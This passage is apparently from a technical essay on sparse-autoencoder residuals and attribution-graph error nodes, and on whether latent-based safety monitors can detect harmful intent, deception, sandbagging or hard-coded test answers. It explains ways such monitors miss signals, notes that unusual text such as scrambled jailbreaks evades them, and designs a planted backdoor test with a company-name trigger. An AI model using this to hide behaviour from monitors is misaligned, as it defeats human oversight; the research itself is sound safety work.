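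Shorter paths may make a graph look more complete than it is. In one case, the per-layer graph had seven steps made up only of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer graph replaced them all with latents in layer 1. If the original model strengthens the signal over several layers, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The unexplained part is then a mismatch between the graph and the model rather than part of the error nodes, and neither score measures that mismatch.

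They tested for such a mismatch by perturbing both the small model and its local replacement and comparing the resulting changes. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but the direction of their responses matched the original slightly less well, so a smaller residual did not make the graph's mechanism more accurate.

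Published graphs also leave out many latents because the full graphs are too large to read. With the default settings, one graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, with the removed latents counted as errors. Keeping 236 nodes raised the completeness to 0.87.

### What the graphs don't explain

Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part of the computation "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries that are too small. They describe their circuits as partial even where they identified an interesting mechanism. In one example, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. They point out that such text is unusual, so the transcoder probably reconstructs it poorly. This seriously limits the method's use in monitoring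 a model for misuse, since attackers can choose unusual text.

Attention is a second unexplained part. An attribution graph holds fixed how much each token attends to every other token, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, which is how attention found the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

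The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Error nodes don't account for this missing computation, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still miss the main part of the computation. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public tool for making these graphs, warns about both problems.

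### Results from 2026

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated the grouping of related latents. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they sorted 458 of Gemma 2 2B's latents into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. An existing human-made version used 21 latents and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. Even with the automated groups, about half of the influence on the output therefore passed through error nodes or ungrouped latents.

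The groups were still useful for controlling the model. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the latents for another state's city and capital and strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, which changed the answer to Austin for 40 of 49 other states. The human-made groups worked for 38, despite their much lower replacement score. So controlling an answer through a few latents is weak evidence that the graph explains most of how the model reaches it.

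*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of error nodes. On ten samples from Llama-2-7B-chat, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them.

The first number is low by construction, since adding the errors back should make the divergence exactly zero. The remaining 0.0014 is probably numerical imprecision. The second number mainly shows that the transcoders were poor substitutes for the MLPs. Each had only 4,096 latents, no more than the model's residual stream has dimensions. Guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a divergence of at most ln(32,000), or about 10.4, so the model without error nodes did far worse than guessing. Ten samples are enough to establish such a large gap, but Wagle and colleagues did not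 compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size, so their result doesn't show that the residual contained structured computation.

### Does the residual stay fixed?

When we treat error nodes in a graph as constants, we assume that they don't respond when we change a latent. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows why this assumption can fail with TopK SAEs.

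Suppose two perpendicular latents compete for the last active place in the next layer's SAE. The first scores 1.01 and is active, while the second scores 0.99 and is not. An intervention in the earlier layer changes the scores to 0.99 and 1.01, so the latents swap places. The activation moves by only 0.03, but the reconstruction changes by 1.43 because it loses one latent and gains another. The residual must therefore change by 1.40 in almost the opposite direction.

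Such swaps are common. When Li removed single latents in five pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models, the set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases. In the median case, the latents that switched on or off changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed, and the change in the residual cancelled the excess.

Li then proposed a graph that predicts which latents will switch. It reduced the median error in the predicted latent strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would score 1. The surprise came when Li inserted these predictions into Pythia-70M during a subject–verb task, keeping the residual at its value from before the intervention:

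| Prediction | Average error in the verb preference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph, no switching | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Li's graph, with switching | 0.285 |

More accurate latents gave worse predictions of the output because the residual no longer matched them. Dropping the residual's change also made predictions across two layers inaccurate. When Li converted the predicted latents back into an activation between the layers, the relative error was 0.88 to 1.00. Following the change through the residual stream without using the middle SAE reduced the error to 0.05.

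The residual is therefore partly a by-product of which latents the SAE selects, so an error node's effect can't be read as the effect of a separate hidden mechanism. The problem was much smaller for ReLU SAEs, whose latents switch on gradually. Li's output test covers one task and one pair of TopK SAEs, and it is unclear how far it applies to cross-layer transcoders. The transcoders' JumpReLU latents also switch on abruptly, but they do so at fixed thresholds, whereas a TopK SAE keeps only a set number of the most active latents.

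### Decompositions without error nodes

An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a circuit made of neurons needs no error nodes for the MLPs. Marks and colleagues' results made such circuits look impractical, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control behaviour on their subject–verb benchmark, and that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream, and because controlling a behaviour may take fewer nodes than reproducing it.

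If the newer result holds for other behaviours, researchers could trace a circuit without a reconstruction residual. They would still have to work out what each neuron does, and the many neurons outside the circuit would remain unexplained. But they could examine these neurons one at a time, which is an improvement over having a single unlabelled vector.

Other researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They aim to write the weights as a sum of simpler components, only a few of which matter for any one input. If the components add up exactly to the original weights, there is no overall residual. But an explanation of a single input that leaves out some components still has a residual, equal to their combined effect. For example, if three components contribute 5, 0.4 and −0.3 to an output of 5.1, an explanation that uses only the first leaves 0.1 unexplained. In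 principle, weight decomposition could also cover the weights that determine attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues mention early successes with it, but only in small-scale settings, which don't show whether it would account for what SAEs miss in a model such as Gemma.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains the network itself with most of its weights set to zero. This could make new models easier to trace without a separate dictionary. But a circuit found in such a model may not match the one an ordinary model uses for the same task.

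## Harmful-intent detection: what is lost in the reconstruction

Subject–verb agreement is common in text and has a clear right answer. A safety monitor has to detect things that are rarer and harder to define, such as a user seeking help to harm someone. An SAE may leave the evidence for such things in the residual.

### The Google DeepMind study

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of this so far. They ran prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained probes at layer 20 to detect harmful intent. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

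The experiment used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test (on kinds of prompts absent from training). The test prompts came from different datasets and included two new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). The training and test sets both contained harmless requests about harmful-sounding text, such as counting its words, so a probe could not succeed just by reacting to alarming language.

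The dense probe did better on the new prompts than sparse probes on SAE latents. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on the validation prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, and the best single latent could not fit the training set. Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to have the advantage on new prompts. A dense probe reads every coordinate of the activation and could pick up accidental patterns in the training data, so they thought a sparse probe, which reads only a few latents, would be more likely to rely on concepts that carry over.

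The sparse probes might have failed only because they read too few latents, so Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the full reconstruction x̂. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kinds | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
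| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The study's summary describes the reconstruction probes as "significantly worse" out of distribution, while its discussion of related work describes them as "slightly worse" in general. How much the loss matters depends on the use. An AUROC of about 0.951 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 49 of 1,000 pairs, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the dense probe on activations. If the scores in each class were Gaussian with equal spread, and a monitor could flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the probe on activations would miss about 2% of harmful prompts and the probe on reconstructions would miss about half. Real scores are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, but with a strict limit on false alarms, an AUROC loss of 0.048 could cause a monitor to miss many more harmful prompts.

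The loss is also too large to be sampling error. With 3,850 prompts divided evenly between the classes, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 is about 0.004. But the test included only two new jailbreaks, so the loss could be quite different for others.

Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the loss, although it closed about half of the gap for sparse probes. Smith and colleagues had suspected that the original SAEs did poorly because their training text contained no chat responses from the model. They also tried training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some latents before fine-tuning, and adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data. None made a clear difference, so a lack of relevant training text seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

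Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They did not conclude that SAEs were useless, and they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

### Three ways to fail

A monitor built on latents could fail because the reconstruction lacks the information, because the information is spread over many latents, or because a sparse probe picks latents that track an accidental pattern. Smith and colleagues considered all of these and guessed that a mixture was responsible. Different comparisons would isolate them:

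| Failure | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction lacks the information | Dense probes on x and on x̂, both trained and tested on the new kinds of prompts |
| The information is spread over many latents | Sparse probes with increasing numbers of latents, compared with a dense probe on x̂ |
| The sparse probe picks the wrong latents | Latents selected on the original prompts, compared with latents selected on the new kinds |

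The reconstruction experiment is close to the first comparison, but its probes were trained only on the original prompts. A probe might therefore do poorly on new prompts even if x̂ contained all the information needed to detect harmful intent.

Suppose each activation encodes the user's intent and a surface cue, such as prompt length, that correlates with intent in the training prompts but not in new ones. A probe on the original activation x relies mostly on intent because it is the clearer signal. If an SAE drops intent and keeps the cue, a probe on its reconstructions can use only the cue. If an SAE keeps both but adds noise to intent, the probe relies mostly on the cue.

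| Probe | SAE that drops intent | SAE that adds noise to intent |
|---|---|---|
| On x̂, trained on old prompts and tested on new ones | Chance | Poor |
| On x̂, trained and tested on new prompts | Chance | Fairly accurate |
| On the residual e | Accurate | Chance |

The DeepMind comparison would give similar results for both SAEs, although only the first has lost the information. Smith and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out that the information is still there, as it is in the second SAE.

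Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that a deception probe can transfer poorly even without an SAE. They trained a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, but its AUROC was only 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then trained a probe on sandbagging examples, using only the activations' 100 main directions of variation in the role-playing data. This probe reached 0.869, so the information was present, but the original probe had learned to use it in a way that didn't transfer.

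### Is the information spread over many latents?

The DeepMind results suggest that harmful intent is spread over several latents, since one latent could not fit the training set but 5 to 20 almost could. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that deception may also be spread over many linear directions. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be more concentrated. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe on SAE latents for Gemma 2 gave large weights to a few latents and almost none to the rest. This probe was still less accurate than a probe on the activations.

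Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when latents can separate a concept's examples from everything else. A single ReLU latent can do so only if a flat boundary separates the examples from all other cases. A concept such as "between 15 and 25 degrees" needs two latents, one for "above 15" and one for "below 25". No set of latents that must all be active together can isolate the concept "below 15 or above 25".

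This theory implies that one latent could have been enough to detect harmful intent. The dense probe separated the prompts almost perfectly with a flat boundary. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents also have flat boundaries, so a latent with the same direction and a suitable threshold would have worked about as well. The geometry of the activations therefore doesn't explain why the SAE had no such latent. Training may have split the concept into several narrower latents, as can happen with base64 text.

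### When a probe picks the wrong latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined individual latents to find out why their probes failed on new kinds of text. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was narrower than the concept it appeared to represent, though it was not spurious.

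They also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, so they could remove the ones that seemed spurious. Removing them improved out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop between familiar and new text. On a third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. Spurious latents therefore explained only a small part of that drop.

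Good latents sometimes exist but are hard to find with the available examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best latents for questions about a passage had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a dense probe. Many of them failed on equations with missing values or questions about celebrities. When the researchers searched again using examples of those questions, they found other latents that worked. Combining more of the original latents improved accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, but on new kinds the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

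Dense probes also varied widely on the new questions, and on celebrities some latents did better than the dense probe. So choosing directions that transfer is a problem for probes in general, and a poor result from an SAE probe is weak evidence that the missing information is in the residual.

### Probing the residual directly

If the SAE has left information about harmful intent in the residual e, a probe trained on e should find it. Smith and colleagues trained probes on activations, latents and reconstructions, but reported none on residuals. Luo and colleagues also reported none in their prompt-injection test. No published study appears to have trained a probe on an SAE's residual to detect harm, deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

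The closest result on deception is in an appendix to Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used an existing probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the answers. A linear probe with weights w gives each activation the score w·x plus a constant, which splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

About 26% of the score came from the reconstruction and 74% from the residual, so a monitor that applied this probe to reconstructions could lose most of the signal. The loss could also be smaller, because these shares may not reflect how much each part helps the probe tell hard-coded answers from genuine solutions. For example, if the residual added 3 to every score, and the reconstruction added 1 for hard-coded answers and subtracted 1 for genuine solutions, the residual would make up most of the score but wouldn't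 help distinguish the two. A new probe trained on reconstructions might also find the same information in another direction.

A study of visual inspection includes a more direct comparison. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, used PatchCore, a detector that compares each part of a photograph with the most similar part of a photograph of a normal object. The more they differ, the more likely the object is to be defective. De Santis and colleagues trained SAEs on these differences and tested the detector on each part of the decomposition, averaging over 40 categories of images:

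| What the detector receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The full difference | 0.872 |
| Only the SAE's reconstruction | 0.837 |
| Only the SAE's residual | 0.870 |

The residual alone was almost as useful as the original signal. The reconstruction also did fairly well, so both parts must contain much of the evidence about defects. De Santis and colleagues therefore kept the residual when they edited latents, reasoning that new defects might not resemble the ones in the SAE's training images.

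These SAEs had only 64 latents, with 4 active at a time. The cosine similarity between their reconstructions and the original differences was about 0.5, so roughly three quarters of the squared length was in the residual. A large language-model SAE leaves a much smaller share, so its residual may be less informative. The experiment shows that a residual can contain most of the information needed for detection, but it doesn't show that this is true for harmful intent in Gemma.

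Like the whiteness test, a residual probe for harmful intent would need a correction for shrinkage, because a scaled-down copy of the activation in the residual would look like information that the reconstruction lacks. Researchers could correct for this by predicting the residual e from the reconstruction x̂ with a linear map, subtracting the prediction and probing the remainder.

They would also need to test the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe could perfectly fit almost any random labelling of 4,046 prompts. The most convincing result would be a residual probe that detects harmful intent in new kinds of prompts where a probe on reconstructions fails even when it has been trained on examples of them.

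### Results on deception and other tasks

The DeepMind study also reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes on activations detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. This agrees with the harmful-intent result, but the comparison alone doesn't show which of the three failures caused the difference.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found almost no difference between latents and activations in Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. Most probes did little better than chance on most of these, with or without an SAE. When they instead trained and tested within each kind, after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive, the AUROCs were:

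| Deception | Probe on activations | Probe on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a game that involves convincing the user of something false | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The latents kept nearly all the linearly readable information about deception, at least on familiar examples. This is compatible with the DeepMind study, where the reconstruction probes also lost almost nothing on familiar prompts. We can't infer much from either result about how important the residual is for unfamiliar deception, because the transfer probes in Moustafa and colleagues' study were too weak to reveal a loss.

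Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help on a wider range of tasks. They collected 113 classification datasets, on topics from grammar to news headlines, and ran them through Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then measured its accuracy on test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the options. The SAE probes did best on the validation data for 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a method does well on validation data by chance.

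They expected SAEs to help more when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no consistent advantage in any of these cases. On eight datasets with shifted test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than a dense probe. Their probes used at most 128 latents, so these results don't separate information lost in the residual from information in latents the probe didn't use.

Anthropic had reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the dense probes combine information from the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

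### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. In the DeepMind study, a prompt kept its "harmful" label when a jailbreak made the model comply. The probe therefore detected a property of the prompt, not the model's decision about it. That is enough for a monitor that flags dangerous requests, but it doesn't explain why the model complied.

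Tiwari and colleagues tested this distinction on a probe for whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, and then they read its activations at layer 20. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing the probe's direction entirely from the activations changed only 18% of the model's answers. The model may rely mostly on other directions, or later layers may compensate.

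They then used an SAE to find out which latents were responsible. They ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared in both lists. Removing different sets of 16 latents had these effects:

| Latents removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
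| Chosen by alignment and how strongly they were active | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The latents most aligned with the probe had a real but small effect. Removing the latents that ranked high on both lists didn't make the model honest either. In a separate sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

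A successful probe on the residual would need a similar follow-up. Researchers could remove the probe's direction from e, leaving x̂ unchanged, and measure whether the model refuses fewer harmful requests than it does after an equally large change in another direction. They could also transplant residuals between runs to test whether the model uses them.

### SAEs as tools for discovery

Some researchers argue that classification is the wrong test for SAEs. Anyone with labelled examples of a known concept can reasonably train a probe for it. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

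In an early version of the DeepMind study's dataset, one of the best SAE latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so probes could use punctuation instead of intent. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main experiments. The SAE may therefore have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score by helping to reveal a flaw in the dataset.

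Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their datasets. A latent for punctuation could partly distinguish AI-written text from human text, because the AI-written examples more often ended with a full stop. Another latent led them to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of that dataset's labels. However, researchers could also find both problems by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

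In a blog post about the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels still called this kind of exploration the best current case for SAEs. It was much easier with existing SAE tools, and they thought an ordinary probe might miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important.

The visual inspection study provides some evidence that descriptions of latents are useful in themselves. De Santis and colleagues had an AI model label each latent as evidence of a defect or as a distraction, then strengthened the defect latents and removed the distractions. This raised the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.886, and from 0.607 to 0.660 on photographs with real changes in lighting, position or background. When they instead classified latents by how well each one detected defects in a small set of example images, the AUROC on the changed photographs fell to 0.564.

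Descriptions can also help without an SAE. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe the main directions of variation in their deception data and judge which would apply more generally. Using only the most promising directions raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.662, and on reports of insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881.

The discovery argument is a good reason to keep using SAEs, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the residual. Browsing latents can reveal an unexpected concept only if the dictionary represents it. If a dangerous behaviour has no latent and nobody has labelled examples of it, neither an SAE nor a probe will find it. Researchers would have to search the residual without labels, for example by reading the texts where it is unusually large or stays similar over many tokens.

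## A planted-behaviour test: whether something dangerous could go unseen

A search of the residual is hard to judge when nobody knows what the residual contains. To address this, researchers could train a known behaviour into a model and measure how much of it a decomposition misses. FVU can't show whether a decomposition misses a dangerous behaviour, because it is an average over all tokens and the behaviour may need very few of them.

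### How little a rare feature adds

Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 100,000 and makes up a quarter of the activation's squared length there. If all activations have about the same length, the feature accounts for 0.25 × 0.00001 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the total variance. A residual of 10% of the variance is 40,000 times as large. An SAE that dropped the feature would have an FVU of 10.00025% instead of 10%.

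The residual would be large on the token itself, but probably on many other tokens too. If the residual were that large on 1% of ordinary tokens, someone reading through the high-residual tokens would find about 1,000 ordinary ones for every one that involved the feature.

A test sample might not include the feature at all. In 250,000 tokens, roughly the number Engels and colleagues used for their regressions, we would expect 2.5 occurrences. If occurrences are independent, the chance of including none is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the feature instead stays active for 100 tokens at a time, the same overall frequency means one episode in 10 million tokens, and the chance of including none is 97.5%. A sample would need about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one episode.

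A wide SAE would probably learn a feature this rare if the training text contained it, although Dorrell's theory allows an optimal dictionary to leave it out. On Gemma 2 9B, going from about 16,000 latents to a million lowered the FVU by 0.09, an average of about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per added latent. A latent for our rare feature would lower it by nearly 30 times that average. If the feature were active on only 1 token in 100 million, the reduction would be about 35 times smaller than the average. And if someone had chosen an unusual trigger for a hidden behaviour, the training text might never contain that trigger, in which case a latent for it would not lower the FVU at all.

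### Behaviour that takes many forms

A behaviour can also be too varied for a sparse code, even if it is common. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, considered an activation with two parts. One is a cue with a fixed direction, such as the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning. The other differs each time the behaviour occurs, and it follows a Gaussian distribution spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each direction. If a TopK code keeps the k largest entries, the average share of the varied part's squared length that it captures has an upper limit:

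share captured ≤ (k/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2)

With 20 active latents and 2,000 directions, the latents can capture at most 18.6% of the varied part. A direct calculation gives about 8%, so more than 90% would end up in the residual. The cue would nearly always survive, even if it had only a hundredth of the varied part's squared length. Its strength would then be about 4.5 standard deviations of the other entries, and an entry needs only about 2.6 to be in the top 1%.

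The theorem gives no information when the varied part has few directions. For example, with 100 directions and 20 active latents, the bound exceeds 1, while the code would capture about 65%. An L1 penalty has a similar effect to TopK, because the captured share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Deception might fit this pattern, since a model can mislead someone in many ways. An SAE might have a latent for a phrase that often accompanies deception but leave most other information about deception in the residual. A monitor built on that latent would fail whenever the phrase was absent. The same problem is one possible reason DeepMind's harmful-intent probes lost accuracy on new kinds of prompts when applied to SAE reconstructions.

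Ma and colleagues tested the idea on reasoning, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the remaining latents they examined, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as paraphrases that kept the reasoning but didn't activate the latent. No latent met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

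These experiments support the first half of the theory, that SAEs learn cues. They don't show that the rest is in the residual. Ma and colleagues examined latents one at a time, and reasoning could be spread across many. Real dictionaries also have far more latents than dimensions, which gives them more ways to approximate the varied part than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

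### How complete a decomposition has to be

Chris Olah and others have hoped that researchers could eventually list every feature in a network. A complete list would support claims about everything a model might do, such as that no feature for deception ever influences its answers to users. (The existence of such a feature would be weak evidence of deception, because a model needs one to understand stories about liars.) Such a claim fails if the list omits even one relevant feature, so this approach to safety needs nearly complete coverage. Writing for Anthropic in 2024, Olah doubted that existing methods could achieve that coverage, since it might be impossible to extract features below some level of rarity without far more efficient dictionary learning.

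In the same note, Olah remarked in passing that rare features matter less because they are uncommon. One could build a more optimistic argument on this, which is plausible for long schemes. To sabotage a project, a model has to keep track of its goal, the people it must fool and the code it is changing, probably over thousands of tokens. Many of the features involved would be common ones that a good dictionary contains, so an auditor might notice the plan even if the dictionary has no latent for sabotage. The argument is weaker for a behaviour that needs only one decision, such as approving flawed code when a certain name appears, because the harm doesn't depend on how often the feature is active.

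Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach will provide near-certainty about advanced systems. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) gives the error in the best decomposition tools as one reason, and adds that tests of a model's outputs have equally serious flaws. Nanda instead proposes combining several imperfect checks. Two checks that each miss 20% of cases would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they failed on the same cases. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) states that the team prioritizes work it can test on measurable tasks over complete understanding.

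A commenter on the first essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the remaining 0.1%. With an SAE, this would mean running the model on reconstructions and discarding the residual. The model would currently perform much worse, given how much Gao and colleagues' largest SAE worsened GPT-4's predictions. Another commenter objected that reconstructions could still carry unwanted content, either through the exact strengths of latents or through latents that don't mean what researchers think. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data support this objection, because most of the reconstruction there came from latents that matched no true feature.

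### Setting up the test

In a planted-behaviour test, one team trains a behaviour into a model, and a second team decomposes the model without knowing what the behaviour is. For example, the first team could fine-tune a chat model to approve of bad business plans whenever the user works for Halden Foods, a fictional company. It would also train a control model on the same plans and company names, but with honest verdicts.

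The second team chooses a layer, trains an SAE on ordinary text, and reports its width, L0 and FVU. It then lists any suspicious latents and ranks a large set of documents by how unusual their residuals are. It must commit to these results before the first team reveals the trigger. If 10 of 100,000 documents contain the trigger, someone reading them in random order would read about 9,000 on average before finding one. If the ranking puts one in the top 50, searching the residual without labels is useful.

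The first team next writes pairs of prompts that are identical except for the trigger, such as "I work at Halden Foods" and "I work at Halton Foods", with the same number of tokens. Each prompt ends by asking for a one-word verdict. The activations in the triggered run (T) and the untriggered run (U) are

x_T = x̂_T + e_T

x_U = x̂_U + e_U

The team can now swap the parts by patching x̂_T + e_U into one run and x̂_U + e_T into another, then count how often the model approves of a bad plan.

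The team should patch every token of the prompt at the chosen layer, so that later layers can get information about the trigger only from the patched activations. If the team patched only the last token, attention could still bring in the trigger from earlier ones. Patching every token also checks the software, because the two unmixed combinations must reproduce the original runs exactly. The verdict has to be a single token. In a longer answer, each new token would pass through the earlier layers, where attention could bring in information from the original prompt.

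Before the exchange, the team should correct for shrinkage, as it would before probing the residual. Here it should move the part of e that x̂ predicts into the reconstruction instead of discarding it, so that the sum of the reconstruction and the residual stays the same.

### Reading the results

Suppose the model approves of bad plans at these rates:

| | Triggered residual | Untriggered residual |
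|---|---|---|
| Triggered reconstruction | 90% | 40% |
| Untriggered reconstruction | 15% | 2% |

If the SAE had captured the whole behaviour, both rates in the top row would be 90% and both in the bottom row 2%. If the behaviour were entirely in the residual, the left column would be 90% and the right column 2%.

The residual's main effect is the average change from swapping it between the triggered and untriggered runs. The triggered residual adds 50 points with a triggered reconstruction and 13 with an untriggered one, for an average of 31.5. The reconstruction's main effect is the average of 75 and 38, or 56.5. The two effects add up to the full difference of 88 points between the original runs, of which the residual contributes about 36%.

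The interaction is the difference between the residual's two effects, 50 − 13 = 37 points. It is tempting to conclude that the network has a mechanism that needs both parts. But percentages compress differences near 0 and 100, so the scale can create an interaction even if the two parts contribute independently. We can check this with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

| | Triggered residual | Untriggered residual | Difference |
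|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered reconstruction | 2.20 | −0.41 | 2.60 |
| Untriggered reconstruction | −1.73 | −3.89 | 2.16 |

On this scale, the residual has nearly the same effect in both rows, and the interaction is only 0.45. The simplest explanation is that the reconstruction and the residual each push the model towards approval, and the verdict depends on their sum.

The 15% would worry a safety team most, because even after someone replaced everything the latents represent about the trigger, the model would approve of bad plans more than seven times as often as normal. But the table doesn't show that a monitor would miss the behaviour. The reconstruction also contains much of the cause, and a latent that responds to the trigger might be enough to raise an alarm.

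### Controls and probes

A mixed activation such as x̂_T + e_U is one that the network would never produce. Li's experiments with TopK SAEs showed that the residual partly compensates for which latents the SAE selects, so combining parts from different runs can do damage that has nothing to do with the trigger. Several controls would separate these effects:

| Activation to insert | What the comparison tests |
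|---|---|
| x_U plus a random vector as long as e_T − e_U | Whether any change of that size causes approval |
| x_U plus the difference between two unrelated real activations, rescaled to that length | Whether the model is simply more sensitive to realistic changes |
| x̂_U plus the residual from another untriggered prompt | Whether any mismatched residual causes approval |
| x̂_T plus the residual from another triggered prompt | Whether the mismatch explains the fall from 90% to 40% |

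If the last control gave 70%, for example, the mismatch would account for 20 of the 50 points lost, and the missing information about the trigger would account for the other 30. The team should also record outputs that are neither approval nor rejection, since a badly damaged model may produce nonsense that lowers the approval rate.

The first team can also train separate probes on x, x̂ and e to distinguish triggered from untriggered prompts, then test them on new business plans and new ways of mentioning the company. A successful probe may only be detecting the company's name, which the model would represent even without the planted behaviour. The team can check this by comparing the results with those from the control model. An AUROC of 0.95 on the residuals of both models would suggest that the probe detects the name. If it were 0.95 for the planted model and 0.60 for the control, the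 probe would be detecting something that the planting added.

These probes require labels, so the second team could not have trained them. Only that team's ranking of documents tests whether someone can find the behaviour in the residual without knowing the trigger.

### How many prompts and how many behaviours

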